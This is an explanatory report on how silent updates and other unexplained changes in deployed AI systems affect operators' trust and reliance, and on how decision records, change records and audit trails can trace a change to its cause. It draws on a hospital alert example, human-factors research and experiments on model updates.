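# Unexplained changes in AI behaviour, operator trust and audit trails

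## Trust, behavioural change and decision trails: the basic ideas

People who work with an AI system learn from experience when to rely on it and when to check its work. What they learn stays useful only while the system behaves the same way. AI systems in use change, often without notice. Researchers in human factors, software engineering and philosophy have asked how these changes affect people's trust and which records would let someone find the cause.

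In a hypothetical hospital ward, an AI system reads laboratory results and alerts the nurses when a patient's kidneys may be failing. Last month it flagged elderly patients whose blood values rose gradually in the days after a hip operation. This month it raises no alerts for very similar patients, and nobody has told the staff of any change. One nurse notices and wonders whether these patients are well or the alert is broken. Her colleagues do not notice the change and assume that patients without alerts are well.

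### Trust and reliance

The nurses and their hospital are *operators*: people or organisations that run, supervise or act on the output of a deployed AI system, as distinct from the developer who builds and updates it. (The word is wider in EU law. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* of the AI Act counts providers, importers and distributors as operators too.)

*Trust* is an operator's willingness to depend on a system when a mistake would have serious consequences. *Reliance* is what the operator does: accepting the output, checking it, overriding it or switching the system off. Reliance often does not match trust. A nurse with too many patients may act on alerts she does not trust because she has no time to check them, while another may trust the alerts completely but check every one because the ward's rules require it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research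 on how people use automated machinery, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour that also depends on workload, time pressure and self-confidence. The word "willingness" comes from an older and more widely used definition. Lee and See would object that it moves trust closer to action and makes it easier to confuse with the other influences on behaviour. Under either definition, a change in reliance is weak evidence of a change in trust.

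Trust is *calibrated* when it matches how well the system performs on the cases at hand. Lee and See call trust that is too high overtrust and trust that is too low distrust, and they describe harm from both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost some of their benefits. On the hospital ward, a nurse who overtrusts the system doesn't check the blood values herself and misses a failing kidney. Distrust leads her to dismiss correct alerts, or leads the ward to switch the system off and miss the cases it would have caught.

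*Over-reliance* and *under-reliance* describe behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure them, uses over-reliance to mean accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance to mean rejecting correct advice. A missing alert is also a kind of advice, so people who take it to mean that nothing is wrong may be over-relying even though they accepted no explicit advice.

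Operators become calibrated mostly by practice. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes users who learn over time what outputs to expect, when to trust them and how to read the warnings, and who may then apply that knowledge to a system it no longer fits. This can happen even when the system has improved. Suppose the old version of the kidney alert judged 80 of 100 patients correctly and the new version judges 85 correctly, but only 70 of those 85 are among the original 80. The *compatibility score* is the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right, here 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. The developer can truthfully report a better product, but the nurses' experience now misleads them on the ten patients whom only the old version judged correctly.

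### Six ways behaviour can change

The *model* is the part of an AI system that training produces, a large set of numerical weights that turn an input into an output. The rest of the system includes the instructions, the thresholds, the databases, and the software that carries data in and results out. Most of the things that could have stopped the kidney alert would not have changed the model.

| What changes | How it could stop the kidney alert | Does the model itself change? |
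|---|---|---|
| The model | The developer retrains or replaces it | Yes |
| Instructions or settings | Someone raises the risk score that triggers an alert | No |
| Surrounding software | The laboratory gives a blood test a new code, and the system no longer finds the result | No |
| Input data | The hospital begins to admit a different mix of patients | No |
| Random variation | The system gives different answers to the same chart on different runs | No |
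| An agent's own choices | A system that plans its own steps skips the look at last week's results | No |

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) similarly sorts the changes that providers make to large AI models after release into three layers. The model layer covers new weights and compressed copies of old ones. The system layer covers the provider's standing instructions to the model, safety filters, document search, tools and routing, which is the choice of which model handles a request. The surface layer covers differences between a company's chatbot and its programming interface. Routing complicates the "No" in the table because a different model can answer a request even when none of the models has changed.

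A *silent update* is a change to a model, its instructions, its settings or the surrounding software that operators are not told about. Abraham and Bucknall use public disclosure as the test, so they count an undisclosed change to a safety filter even if the model's weights stay the same, but not a change with a published notice. The ward needs a stricter test, because a notice on the developer's website does not inform the nurses if nobody passes it on to them. Public notice is also inconsistent. All nine providers in the study offered dated or versioned model names, but only two published a central list showing which dated version each general-purpose name currently stood for.

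When an AI system's behaviour changes, the surrounding software deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had a rule-based alert, with no AI in it, that reminded doctors to test thyroid function in patients who had taken the heart drug amiodarone for a year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but the rule was left unchanged and still used the old code. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so the alert went on appearing for them and became less frequent only gradually. An investigator discovered the fault by chance in February 2013, when the alert failed to appear during a demonstration. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) estimates that 9,774 alerts went missing in between.

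Changes in input data are even harder to identify, because nobody has edited anything. In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused alerts from a widely used model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, after nurses reported too many of them. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier, and the model may have been making errors on an unfamiliar kind of patient. But *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* points out that even accurate alerts can disrupt a hospital short of staff and beds, and more than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. It can be hard for ward staff to tell whether a model is failing or correctly detecting that many patients are severely ill.

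Many language models choose their words partly at random, so a different answer does not necessarily mean that the model has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave a different answer when asked again, at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Anyone who wants to show that an update altered a system has to find a difference larger than this random variation.

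An *agent*, a system that carries out a task in several steps and selects its own tools, adds another kind of variation. It may consult a database on Monday and skip it on Tuesday, and any notes it keeps from earlier tasks can affect how it handles later ones. These changes happen without an update, as do those caused by changed input data or by chance. A rule that developers must announce their updates would therefore cover the first three rows of the table but not the other three.

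### Records, explanations and audit trails

In the invented example, an engineer at the developer raised the score needed for an alert from 0.60 to 0.70 on the third of the month to reduce false alarms. Because of this change, a patient with a score of 0.64 got no alert a week later.

A *decision record* lists the inputs, system version, steps taken, result and any human approval for one output or action. The staff could use this patient's record to find the blood values, the score of 0.64, the threshold of 0.70 and the outcome, which was no alert. They would then know that the system had processed the patient's data and had not crashed, but not that the threshold used to be lower. The hospital would have this record only if the system also logged cases in which it sent no alert.

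A *change record* documents one alteration to the system: what changed, when, who changed it, why and after which tests. The staff would find in it the move from 0.60 to 0.70, the engineer's name, the complaint about false alarms and the trial that preceded the release, but not which of their patients the change affected. For that they need the two kinds of record linked, so that someone can trace a change in behaviour to its cause. This linked set is called a *decision trail*.

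An *explanation* tells the user why the system gave this output for this input. For example, it might attribute a score of 0.64 mostly to the patient's age and a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear. This could be accurate and still be useless to the nurse, who wants to know why a score of 0.64 brought an alert last month and does not now. Ferrario and Hatherley use the term *update opacity* for users' inability to say why an update changed the output for the same input, and they observe that most methods for explaining AI outputs deal only with the current decision.

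An *audit trail* is a decision trail that is time-stamped, protected against alteration and open to checking by someone other than its author. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it in its glossary as a chronological record good enough to reconstruct the sequence of events. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, add that the record must reveal tampering and connect technical changes to the people who approved them. They contrast this with the documentation developers publish when they release a model, which describes the model only at that point. With an audit trail, the hospital's safety office could confirm when and why the threshold changed without relying on the developer's word. *Auditability* is the degree to which an outsider can reconstruct and check what a system did and why.

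Real records can fall short of all this, as they did at the same Boston hospital. An alert that recommended lead tests for two-year-olds fired less often and then stopped in 2009, before returning in 2011. Wright and colleagues first checked the change log that staff kept by hand, but it had no entry for that rule since 2006. They then found a little-known automatic log that had recorded several edits around the right dates, but a software fault had corrupted it and they could not put the edits in order. Finally, they had old backup tapes restored and compared the rule before and after. Someone had added two conditions, on the patient's sex and smoking status, without filling in any values, and the system treated the empty conditions as never met. The investigators estimated that 176,708 alerts were lost over 850 days, though one child could account for several. They established what had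 changed and roughly when, but never learned why. Their best guess is that an engineer meant to edit another rule.

### Four claims

The worry about unexplained changes, and the hope that people place in records, come down to four claims:

1. Operators notice that the system's behaviour has changed.
2. A change that nobody explains lowers their trust.
3. A record lets someone find the cause.
4. Showing operators the cause restores trust that the system deserves.

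Any of these claims could be false while the others are true. If operators do not notice a change, they lose no trust, which may be worse, because they keep relying on a system that now behaves differently. The Boston cases give some reason to fear this when alerts disappear. When a software upgrade flooded the hospital with spurious reminders, many users reported it at once, but Wright and colleagues found that users were less likely to report missing alerts. Reports are only a rough guide to what users notice, though. Wright and colleagues were surprised to learn that users had often known about malfunctions that the hospital's safety leaders and software developers were mostly unaware of.

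The claim that unexplained changes reduce trust mixes two possible causes, worse performance and the lack of an explanation. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, on AI in clinical care, lists damage to user trust among the effects of declining accuracy, which is plausible. But a system that gets worse ought to lose trust, even if the change is explained. To show that the missing explanation does harm of its own, a study has to compare people who see the same change in performance, only some of whom are given an explanation.

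The word "deserves" in the last claim matters just as much. Suppose the change record shows that the engineer tested the new threshold on patients in general, but on nobody recovering from a hip operation. The nurses would then have found the cause, and they would be right to trust the alert less for those patients. If the record raised their trust anyway, it would do harm.

Theory can give reasons to expect each of the four effects but cannot show that any of them occurs. Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of a change or a notice, usually on short tasks where participants have little at stake. Field measurements can establish that deployed systems change and by how much, though rarely whether operators noticed. Surveys record what people say about their trust, which may differ from what they do. Reports on AI incidents and investigations of older safety-critical software show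 in detail which records led to a cause and which were missing, but they cover systems that had already failed and have no comparison group.

Experiments are also weak at separating trust from reliance. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as separate ideas but measure them in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people follow the system's predictions. By that measure, an overworked nurse who follows an alert she does not believe would be counted as trusting the system.

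## Why an unexplained change should matter: theories of trust

Operators can lose trust in an AI system even as it improves, and they can keep trusting a machine they know has a fault. Accuracy alone does not explain this, so a theory of unexplained change has to start with what makes operators trust a system. Most of the available theory comes from research in factories and cockpits, mainly on machines of a fixed design, and needs some adapting to fit AI systems that developers keep updating.

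### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into three bases. *Performance* is what the automation does and has done, including how reliable and predictable it is. *Process* is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as the designers intended. The nurses with the kidney alert may have all three: months of correct alerts, a rough idea that the system looks for rising creatinine, and the knowledge that the hospital bought it to catch failing kidneys early.

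An unexplained change most directly damages trust based on process, because the system no longer works the way the nurses thought it did and nobody has told them what changed. Trust based on performance suffers too, even if the new version is just as accurate, because the nurses cannot tell how much of their experience with the old version still applies. Damage to trust based on purpose is less certain. Lee and See point out that a machine, though it has no intentions of its own, embodies those of its designers. If the developer raises a threshold without telling the ward, the nurses may suspect that it did so for its own convenience.

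A little evidence supports putting process first. In a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and rated their trust on a separate scale for each basis. Changes in the plant's performance mostly affected the performance ratings, but the presence or absence of a fault had its largest effect on the process ratings. People seem to take a fault as a sign that something is wrong inside the machine. Lee and See also argue that trust with only one basis is fragile. If so, an operator who knows a system only by its track record has the most to lose from a silent update.

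A fault's predictability matters about as much as its size. In the studies that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable results hurt trust more than a large fault that always produced the same error, probably because operators can work around a constant error. People kept relying on faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand. A lasting fault reduced trust only until operators understood it and learned to allow for it. This is the best support in the older literature for the idea that an explanation protects trust, since the machine itself had not improved. But most of these studies used simplified simulations, and someone who has learned a fault by working with it knows more than someone who has read a notice about it.

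Trust also lags behind the machine. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation describes the lag. In its simplest form this is

dT/dt = (T* − T)/τ

where T is the operator's trust, T* is the level at which it would settle if the system stayed as it is, and τ is a time constant. After a change, trust closes about 63% of the gap in time τ and about 95% in 3τ. In experiments that Lee and Moray published in 1994, a time-series equation of this family accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in how operators relied on the automation. The equation has an awkward consequence for AI systems. If an operator's τ is two weeks and the developer changes the system every week, her trust never catches up.

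### Automation surprise

Lee and See explain what happens to trust once an operator has seen something odd. The best work on how she comes to see it is from aviation. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) summarises a series of studies of airline pilots and cockpit automation. An *automation surprise* occurs when the automated flight system surprises the crew by doing, or failing to do, something. Pilots describing incidents asked questions such as "What is it doing now?" and "Why did it do this?"

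The trouble starts before the surprise, when the crew is wrong about what the system will do next. This can happen because a pilot made a wrong entry or because of an *indirect mode change*, in which the system switches to a different way of operating because of its own logic and sensor readings, without a direct command. The cockpit displays contain information about the change, but crews generally notice the problem only when the aircraft misbehaves, for example by flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. By then they may have little time to recover.

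Woods and Sarter find the risk greatest when automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users have gaps in their understanding of how it works in different situations, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. A silent update meets all three conditions. Nobody on the ward asked for the kidney alert to change, the nurses' understanding of it was sound until the day it changed, and nothing on the screen looks different. In one respect the nurses are worse off than the pilots. An airline can in principle teach its crews every mode of an aircraft, although training managers told Woods and Sarter that they never have the time, but an update makes even good training out of date. A change is also much harder to notice on the ward, because a missing alert is far less obvious than an aircraft at the wrong altitude.

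Displaying the information does not solve this. Woods and Sarter distinguish the *availability* of data, meaning only that it is present somewhere, from its *observability*, which concerns the mental work needed to interpret it. Modern cockpits displayed the current mode in small labels that they call crude, and one pilot told them that "changes can always sneak in unless you stare at it." Woods and Sarter wanted displays that draw attention to transitions and to what will happen next. By that standard, a version number in the corner of the nurses' screen would make the update available but hardly observable.

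A surprise can change how people rely on a system without making them distrust it in general. Airlines and pilots responded with cautionary notes, fixed procedures for particular tasks, and rules against using certain features. One training manager said the most important thing to learn was when to switch the automation off. Some of these changes in reliance look sensible. An operator can stop using a system for one task and trust it as much as before for the others, provided she knows which task is affected.

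Researchers disagree about where the failure lies. *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) contrasts a normative model of individual cognition with an account of sensemaking based on distributed cognition, the idea that thinking is spread over people and their tools. The choice between them affects the remedy. If the fault is one nurse's mistaken idea, a clear notice might correct it. On the distributed account, it would matter just as much whether the night shift, the laboratory and the developer's support desk could piece together what each had seen.

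### Update opacity

In *A moving target in AI-assisted decisionmaking*, the philosopher Hatherley (2025) introduced the term *update opacity*. It applies when human experts cannot, on inspection, explain in general why the current version of a model gives output y for an input x when a previous version gave a different output z. He treats it as a subtype of *inference opacity*, the inability to explain why a model gives y for x at all.

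In Hatherley's example, a doctor enters three findings into a diagnostic system and accepts its diagnosis. The system is then updated. A second patient matches the first in every relevant respect, but the same three findings now produce a different diagnosis. The doctor already had to weigh the system's diagnosis against her own, and now she also has to weigh it against the system's earlier one. She cannot assume that the newer diagnosis is better, because adding training data sometimes lowers a model's accuracy, but Hatherley worries that tired users will assume it anyway.

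In a variant, the doctor gets the two different answers on the same day at two hospitals, because each hospital has updated its own copy with its own data. Hatherley calls change over time *diachronic evolution* and difference between sites *synchronic variation*. Both terms come from Hatherley and Sparrow (2023), *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, a paper on medical systems that keep learning after deployment. They concede that clinicians have always coped with new tools and with hospitals that set up the same device differently, but worry that a system that keeps learning may change faster than clinicians can adapt. Developers can prevent variation between sites by training all the copies on a shared pool of data, but this takes computing equipment that some hospitals can't afford, and it may serve some groups of patients worse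 than a locally tuned copy would. Where sites keep locally trained copies, a developer's central list of versions would not be enough to explain a changed output, so each site would need its own change records.

Hatherley considers the objection that this argument holds AI to a double standard. Human experts change their minds without notice, and committees revise clinical guidelines for reasons that many doctors never learn. He replies that unexplained change causes trouble in these cases too. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, frequent changes to recommendations on protective equipment, made without clear reason, led to confusion and distrust among doctors. He adds that a human expert can answer questions about why her advice has changed, and that one AI system can affect millions of decisions. The point about scale is stronger, since people's explanations of their own changes of mind are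 not always accurate. The pandemic example is also useful as a case of unexplained change and lost trust that didn't involve AI, although the advice may also have lost trust by being wrong.

How much a record can help depends on what it means to "say why". Suppose the developer had retrained the kidney model instead of raising the threshold. A complete change record would give the date, the new training data and the test results, but still nobody could say why this patient's score fell from 0.72 to 0.64. Read strictly, Hatherley's definition describes a problem that no log can solve. Ferrario and Hatherley relax it, so that a user can say why if she understands enough to identify the main basis of the difference, communicate it and act on it. They also extend the idea from models to thresholds, data pipelines and other parts of the system that can alter an output or what it means to the user.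 The looser reading suits operators better, since a nurse needs to know which patients to check and doesn't need an account of the model's weights. It is also easier to satisfy, and developers might be tempted to offer only a vague explanation.

On this reading, update opacity is a failure of access, and Ferrario and Hatherley describe three ways in which it arises:

- **The information does not exist in a usable form.** The developer kept no log of the threshold change, or overwrote the old version.
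- **The information exists but the user cannot reach it.** The entry sits in the developer's internal system, is scattered over several departments, or turns up after the nurse has had to decide.
- **The information reaches the user but she cannot use it.** The notice announces a recalibrated operating point and improved precision, and she has no idea that it concerns her hip patients.

Better logging solves only the lack of information. Ferrario and Hatherley expect notices about every change to overload their readers, so a hospital that forwards every log to the ward may make matters worse. They propose disclosing a change only when it passes a set threshold of relevance. They also note that a user who understands a change may still be unable to act on it, for instance because she cannot get a second opinion or escalate her doubts.

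Explanations of individual outputs do not fill the gap either, because they cover only the current version. Hatherley adds that they are only approximate, so they can give a reassuring rationale for a wrong answer. He suggests explanations that compare a real case from before the update with one from after, but expects them to have the same weakness. Another option is to choose updates with a high compatibility score, so that less changes.

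### How much trust should one odd failure cost?

A small calculation, using an example invented for this report, shows why the missing explanation could matter so much. An operator has watched a system produce 200 outputs, 190 of them correct. It then fails in a way she has never seen before. How much should her estimate of its accuracy drop?

Assume that she began with a *uniform prior*, meaning she thought every accuracy from 0 to 100% equally likely before she saw any output. After s correct outputs out of n, she should then expect an accuracy of (s + 1)/(n + 2). Before the odd failure, this is 191/202, or 94.6%. The accuracy she should expect after the failure depends on what she believes about the system.

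| What she believes after the failure | Calculation | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The system is the same as before | 191/203 | 94.1% |
| There is a 30% chance that someone replaced it | 0.7 × 0.941 + 0.3 × 0.333 | 75.9% |
| A change record confines the change to 10% of cases, and this was one of them | 0.9 × 0.946 + 0.1 × 0.333 | 88.4% |

The figure of 0.333 is her estimate for a system when all she knows is that it failed once, calculated as (0 + 1)/(1 + 2). If the system is unchanged, the failure lowers her estimate by only half a percentage point, because 200 earlier outputs outweigh it. If she suspects a 30% chance that the system was replaced, the same failure lowers her estimate by almost 19 points. The change record restores about two thirds of that loss by documenting that the system has changed.

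She needs very little suspicion before the failure to reach 30% after it. With a uniform prior, a new system has a 50% chance of failing on its first output, while the old one has a chance of 11/202, or about 5%. A failure is therefore about nine times as likely if the system has been replaced, which raises a prior suspicion of 4.5% to 30%. If she had put the chance of replacement at 30% before the failure, it would rise to about 80% and her estimate of accuracy would drop to 46%.

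Much of this effect comes from the uniform prior, which is harsh for a replacement system because a new version usually comes from the same developer and resembles the old one. Suppose she expects 90% accuracy of any new version, with as much confidence as eight correct outputs and no errors would have given her. After one failure she would expect 9/11, or 82%. The estimate under a 30% suspicion is then 90.4%, and the estimate with the change record is 93.3%. The suspicion lowers her estimate by about 4 points instead of 19. The effect has the same direction as before, but its size depends heavily on how much continuity she expects from the developer.

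The example also assumes that outputs are independent, that all errors are equally serious, and that the old version was as accurate on the affected 10% of cases as on the rest. It has the operator learn at once whether each output was right and fully believe the change record. Real operators do not calculate like this. Lee and See think that such models overstate people's capacity for calculation and leave out feeling, and they note that trust tends to reflect a machine's worst behaviour. One odd failure might reduce trust much more than it does in the example.

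### Losing trust may be the right response

It is sensible for an operator to trust a system less when it has changed and nobody can say how. The estimate of 76% follows from what she knows, so it is not a bias for a communications team to correct. Lee and See's first recommendation to designers is to aim for appropriate trust, not greater trust. Defending change records on the ground that they keep trust high therefore starts from the wrong goal.

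A better defence is that the record sharply lowers the operator's trust in the cases where it should be lower. Without the record, she expects every output to have a 76% chance of being right. With it, she expects 94.6% on nine cases in ten and 33% on the tenth. If she checks any output that she thinks is less than 90% likely to be right, she checks all of the next 100 outputs without the record and about ten with it. In Lee and See's terms, her trust has gained *functional specificity*, which means that it attaches to parts of the system rather than to the whole. Some of the experiments they review suggest that people can trust in this way, because a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

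A justified loss of trust can also outlast its cause. People who turn off an automatic pump controller and work the pump by hand no longer see how the controller would have performed. Lee and See suggest this is one reason trust doesn't recover fully after reliability improves. Nurses on a ward that has switched off an alert likewise get no new evidence about it, so a change record may be one of their few reasons to try it again.

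Part of the objection still holds. If a developer could have explained a change but did not, the hospital has learned something about the developer and may reasonably trust its other products less. A late explanation should not restore that trust, because it corrects the nurses' understanding of how the system works but gives them no reason to expect notice of the next change.

### Records can be a show

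A harder objection draws on *The Audit Society* (1997), accounting scholar Michael Power's study of how auditing spread through British public life. Power argued that auditors increasingly examined an organisation's systems of control rather than the work itself, and that organisations learned to produce whatever an auditor could check. People could then feel reassured without knowing how well the work was done. In the kidney alert case, a hospital might learn that the developer has a certified change procedure and that every change has a ticket, an approval and a completed test form. All of this could be true of the change that made the alert miss patients after hip operations.

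The philosopher Onora O'Neill made a related argument in her 2002 Reith Lectures, published as *A Question of Trust*. She held that we should aim to trust people and institutions that are trustworthy, rather than to increase trust in general. Detailed targets and reporting requirements can distract professionals from their real work, and openness does little to stop deception, since people who know that others will read their records may write them with that in mind. For example, an engineer who expects a lawyer to read the change log has a reason to write a vague entry such as "routine recalibration".

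The psychology of trust gives both of them some support. Lee and See report that rules and legalistic remedies fail to restore trust after someone has violated basic values, and can damage it further. They also find that people's trust often depends on surface features with no obvious link to a system's capabilities, and that it tends to rise when a display presents concrete details in a consistent, clearly organised way. A well-designed log presents details in this way, so a clear, detailed record of a bad change could raise trust when it ought to fall.

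The best reply to Power is that his argument applies most strongly to evidence about procedures, while a decision trail can also contain evidence about the work itself. If the developer has kept the old version and the patient's inputs, an outsider can run both versions on the same patient and see whether the alert appears. The result could contradict a false entry in the log. A certificate for the change procedure doesn't allow this test. The reply works only if somebody outside the developer has the access, skill and time to run the comparison. It also doesn't address the engineering time that documentation takes away from testing the alert on hip patients.

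O'Neill objects to accountability that gives people nothing they can use to judge whom to trust, but she favours independent scrutiny and information that people can check. On her view, a good record must be able to lower trust as well as raise it. Experimenters can test for this by showing operators the records of a sound change and of a careless one. If the operators come to trust both systems more, Power's suspicion is right, at least for those records and those readers. If their trust rises for the sound change and falls for the careless one, they have learned something from the records.

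## Experiments in which the system changes without notice

Nurses who aren't told about an update can learn of it only from the system's output. Experimenters can put people in the same position by swapping the model between tasks without telling them, then asking what they noticed.

### Can people tell that the model has changed?

Civil War Photo Sleuth is a website for identifying unknown people in American Civil War photographs. A user submits a portrait, face-recognition software ranks similar faces from the archive, and the user decides whether any show the same person. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) built a copy of the site's search page and recruited 252 paid participants through the recruitment service Prolific. Each participant searched for matches in eight trials. In each trial, the software randomly selected one of two Microsoft face-recognition models,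 one from 2017 and one from 2021, and nobody told the participants which.

On the photographs used in the study, the newer model found 76% of the true matches and the older one found 54%. The older model returned an average of 378 faces per search, and the newer one returned 20. From the second trial on, participants said whether they thought the model was the same as in the previous trial. To help them, the page showed the number of results, the waiting time and their own accuracy rating for both trials.

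Over 1,764 of these comparisons, participants were right 48.87% of the time. They were right in 56.98% of cases when the model had changed and in 38.38% when it had not. Mohanty and colleagues describe this as being better at identifying changes than at recognising that nothing had changed. The figures support a bleaker reading, because participants answered "changed" for 57% of the pairs with a change and 62% of the pairs without one. They leaned towards that answer in both cases, so their answers were no use for telling whether the model had changed. The percentages imply that it had changed in about 56% of pairs, which means that answering "changed" every time would have beaten the average participant by about seven percentage points.

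The change is hard to detect partly because nearly every trial used a different portrait. Only one portrait came up twice, once with each model. A hard portrait gives poor results with either model, so a participant who sees worse results can't tell whether the model or the portrait is the cause. This makes the experiment more like the hospital ward, where the nurses never see the same patient twice.

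More surprisingly, neither the number of results nor the waiting time, which the experimenters varied between a few seconds and 12, had a significant effect on how well participants told the models apart. A drop from several hundred results to about twenty is a large clue, and it was on the screen, but in Woods and Sarter's terms it was *available* without being *observable*. Participants relied on their own accuracy ratings instead. Mohanty and colleagues interpret the coefficient for those ratings in opposite directions in two places. The plausible interpretation is the one in their results section, that people more readily said the models differed when their two ratings were further apart.

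### Ratings can follow a change that nobody recognises

Although the same participants could not say when the model had changed, they correctly rated the newer model as more accurate, at 33.62 on a scale from −100 to 100, against 18.32 for the older one. Their ratings seem to have depended on what happened in each trial. Ratings rose by about 24 points for each face that a participant judged to be another view of the same person, and fell by about 7 for each face judged to be a different person.

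An update can therefore lower an operator's opinion of a system even if she never recognises that the system has changed. She may notice only that it has been disappointing lately. This complicates the first two claims about unexplained change.

These ratings are an unreliable guide to quality, though, because they rose with the number of matches people believed they had found, whether or not the matches were real. When the search results contained no true match, participants still had a false-positive rate of 25.4% with the older model and 27.5% with the newer one. The odds that they would call a given face a match were 46% higher with the newer model. A model might therefore earn better ratings just by returning more convincing lookalikes.

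Participants identified 62.64% of the true matches that appeared in the results with the newer model and 56.05% with the older. With either model, about 81% of the matches they claimed were correct. Mohanty and colleagues call the gain minimal, but their measure leaves out every match that the model failed to retrieve. Multiplying each model's retrieval rate by the participants' identification rate gives an estimate of the share of all true matches that people would find. It comes to about 30% with the older model (0.54 × 0.56) and 48% with the newer (0.76 × 0.63). The estimate is rough because it combines averages from two separate tests. Still, people probably got a good part of the newer model's benefit without knowing that anything had changed.

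With the newer model, participants spent 16.7 seconds less on each search, made one fewer comparison and scrolled through 11.6 fewer results, no doubt partly because there were fewer to scroll through. *Believing* that the model had changed made almost no difference. Participants who believed this looked at about two more results, but the effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and the study ran many tests without correcting for their number. They did not make more comparisons or take longer over them. If operators on a ward behave the same way, a vague suspicion that "something is different" will not lead them to check more carefully.

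### Theories that users invent

In April 2023 the real website added the newer model beside the older one, with a button to switch between them. Mohanty and colleagues asked ten active users to keep a two-week diary while investigating ten photographs each. The users knew there was a new model but received no description of it, so the change was unexplained but not hidden. They preferred the newer model for 54 photographs, the older for 27 and a combination of both for 19. Seven of the ten favoured the newer model overall. Some of the others enjoyed having hundreds of results to browse.

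The diaries contain conflicting *folk theories*, Mohanty and colleagues' term for people's informal accounts of how a system works. One user thought that the newer model focused on facial hair, another on the eyes and nose, and a third on hairstyle. Two suspected that the older model took headgear into account. One decided that the newer model could read words written on the photographs. Two found the older model slower, although both models took the same time, and one of these users explained its slowness by saying that it "produced far more results".

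These users were experienced and interested, and they still guessed even though they knew the model had changed. Such guesses are harmless in a hobby but can cause harm elsewhere. Suppose a kidney alert starts missing hip patients, but a nurse decides that it has stopped working for patients with diabetes. She will check the diabetic patients by hand and keep trusting the alert for the hip patients. A wrong theory may be worse than none, because it uses up her checking time on the wrong patients. With ten volunteers, the diary study can show that such guessing happens readily, but not how common it is.

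### When new errors fall where people trust the system

Participants in the photo search had to judge every face themselves, so a better model helped them even if they knew nothing about it. Many operators instead learn which outputs they can accept without checking, and a better model can then harm them. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with a game that has shaped most later thinking about updates.

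Workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, sorted objects into defective and not defective with the help of an AI assistant. The objects differed in shape, colour and size. The experimenters assigned the right answers at random, so workers could not get better at the sorting itself, but they could learn where the assistant made mistakes, for example on every blue, square object. In each round, a worker could accept the assistant's recommendation, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or press "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. She then saw the result.

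Bansal and colleagues gave workers an assistant that was right 80% of the time, then replaced it at round 75 of 150 with a version that was right 85% of the time. For some workers, the new version's errors followed the same pattern as before. For others, it made errors on only a subset of the objects the old version got wrong, such as those that were small as well as blue and square. For a third group, it made errors on objects that the old version got right.

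The table shows why this matters by giving the expected earnings per round for three ways of playing. The last column assumes the extreme case, in which the new version makes errors only on objects that the old version got right.

| What the worker does | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Presses "compute" every time | 0 cents | 0 cents |
| Accepts every recommendation | 0 cents | 1.0 cent |
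| Accepts only where the old version was right | 3.2 cents | 0.2 cents |

The update helps a user who accepted everything the system recommended and never learned its error pattern. A user who had learned the old pattern perfectly loses nearly all the benefit of that knowledge, and she does worse than the first user until she learns the new pattern. If the new errors are only a subset of the old ones, she continues to earn 3.2 cents and doesn't need to know about the update.

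Workers whose updated assistant made errors in new places scored lower than workers who kept the older, less accurate one. Compatible updates raised scores. The drop was temporary, because workers learned the new pattern of errors and their scores levelled off again. But they saw after every round whether they had been right, and the experimenters had made the errors follow a rule simple enough to learn. The nurses have neither advantage. Ward staff may discover a missed kidney failure days later, and perhaps never connect it with the alert.

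The game measured workers' reliance on the assistant through their earnings and choices. A worker who kept accepting bad recommendations after round 75 may have trusted the assistant as much as before, or may not yet have worked out which recommendations to refuse.

### What the compatibility score measures

Bansal and colleagues proposed the compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct cases that the new one also gets right, to put a number on this problem. Write h₁ for the old model and h₂ for the new one, and let A(x, h(x)) be 1 if the model's recommendation for case x is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is

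C(h₁, h₂) = Σ A(x, h₁(x)) · A(x, h₂(x)) / Σ A(x, h₁(x))

with both sums running over all the cases. A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors.

Their illustration is a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will have to return to hospital after discharge. After a year of using it, she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces the model, which is 95% accurate, with one that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on the elderly. In an invented example with 1,000 patients, the old model is correct for 950 and the new one for 980. All 20 of the new model's errors are on patients the old one got right, so both are correct for 930 and the score is 930/950, or 0.979. Now suppose that all 20 errors are among the 100 elderly patients.

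| Patients | Number | Old model right | New model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elderly | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| All others | 900 | 850 | 900 |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 980 |

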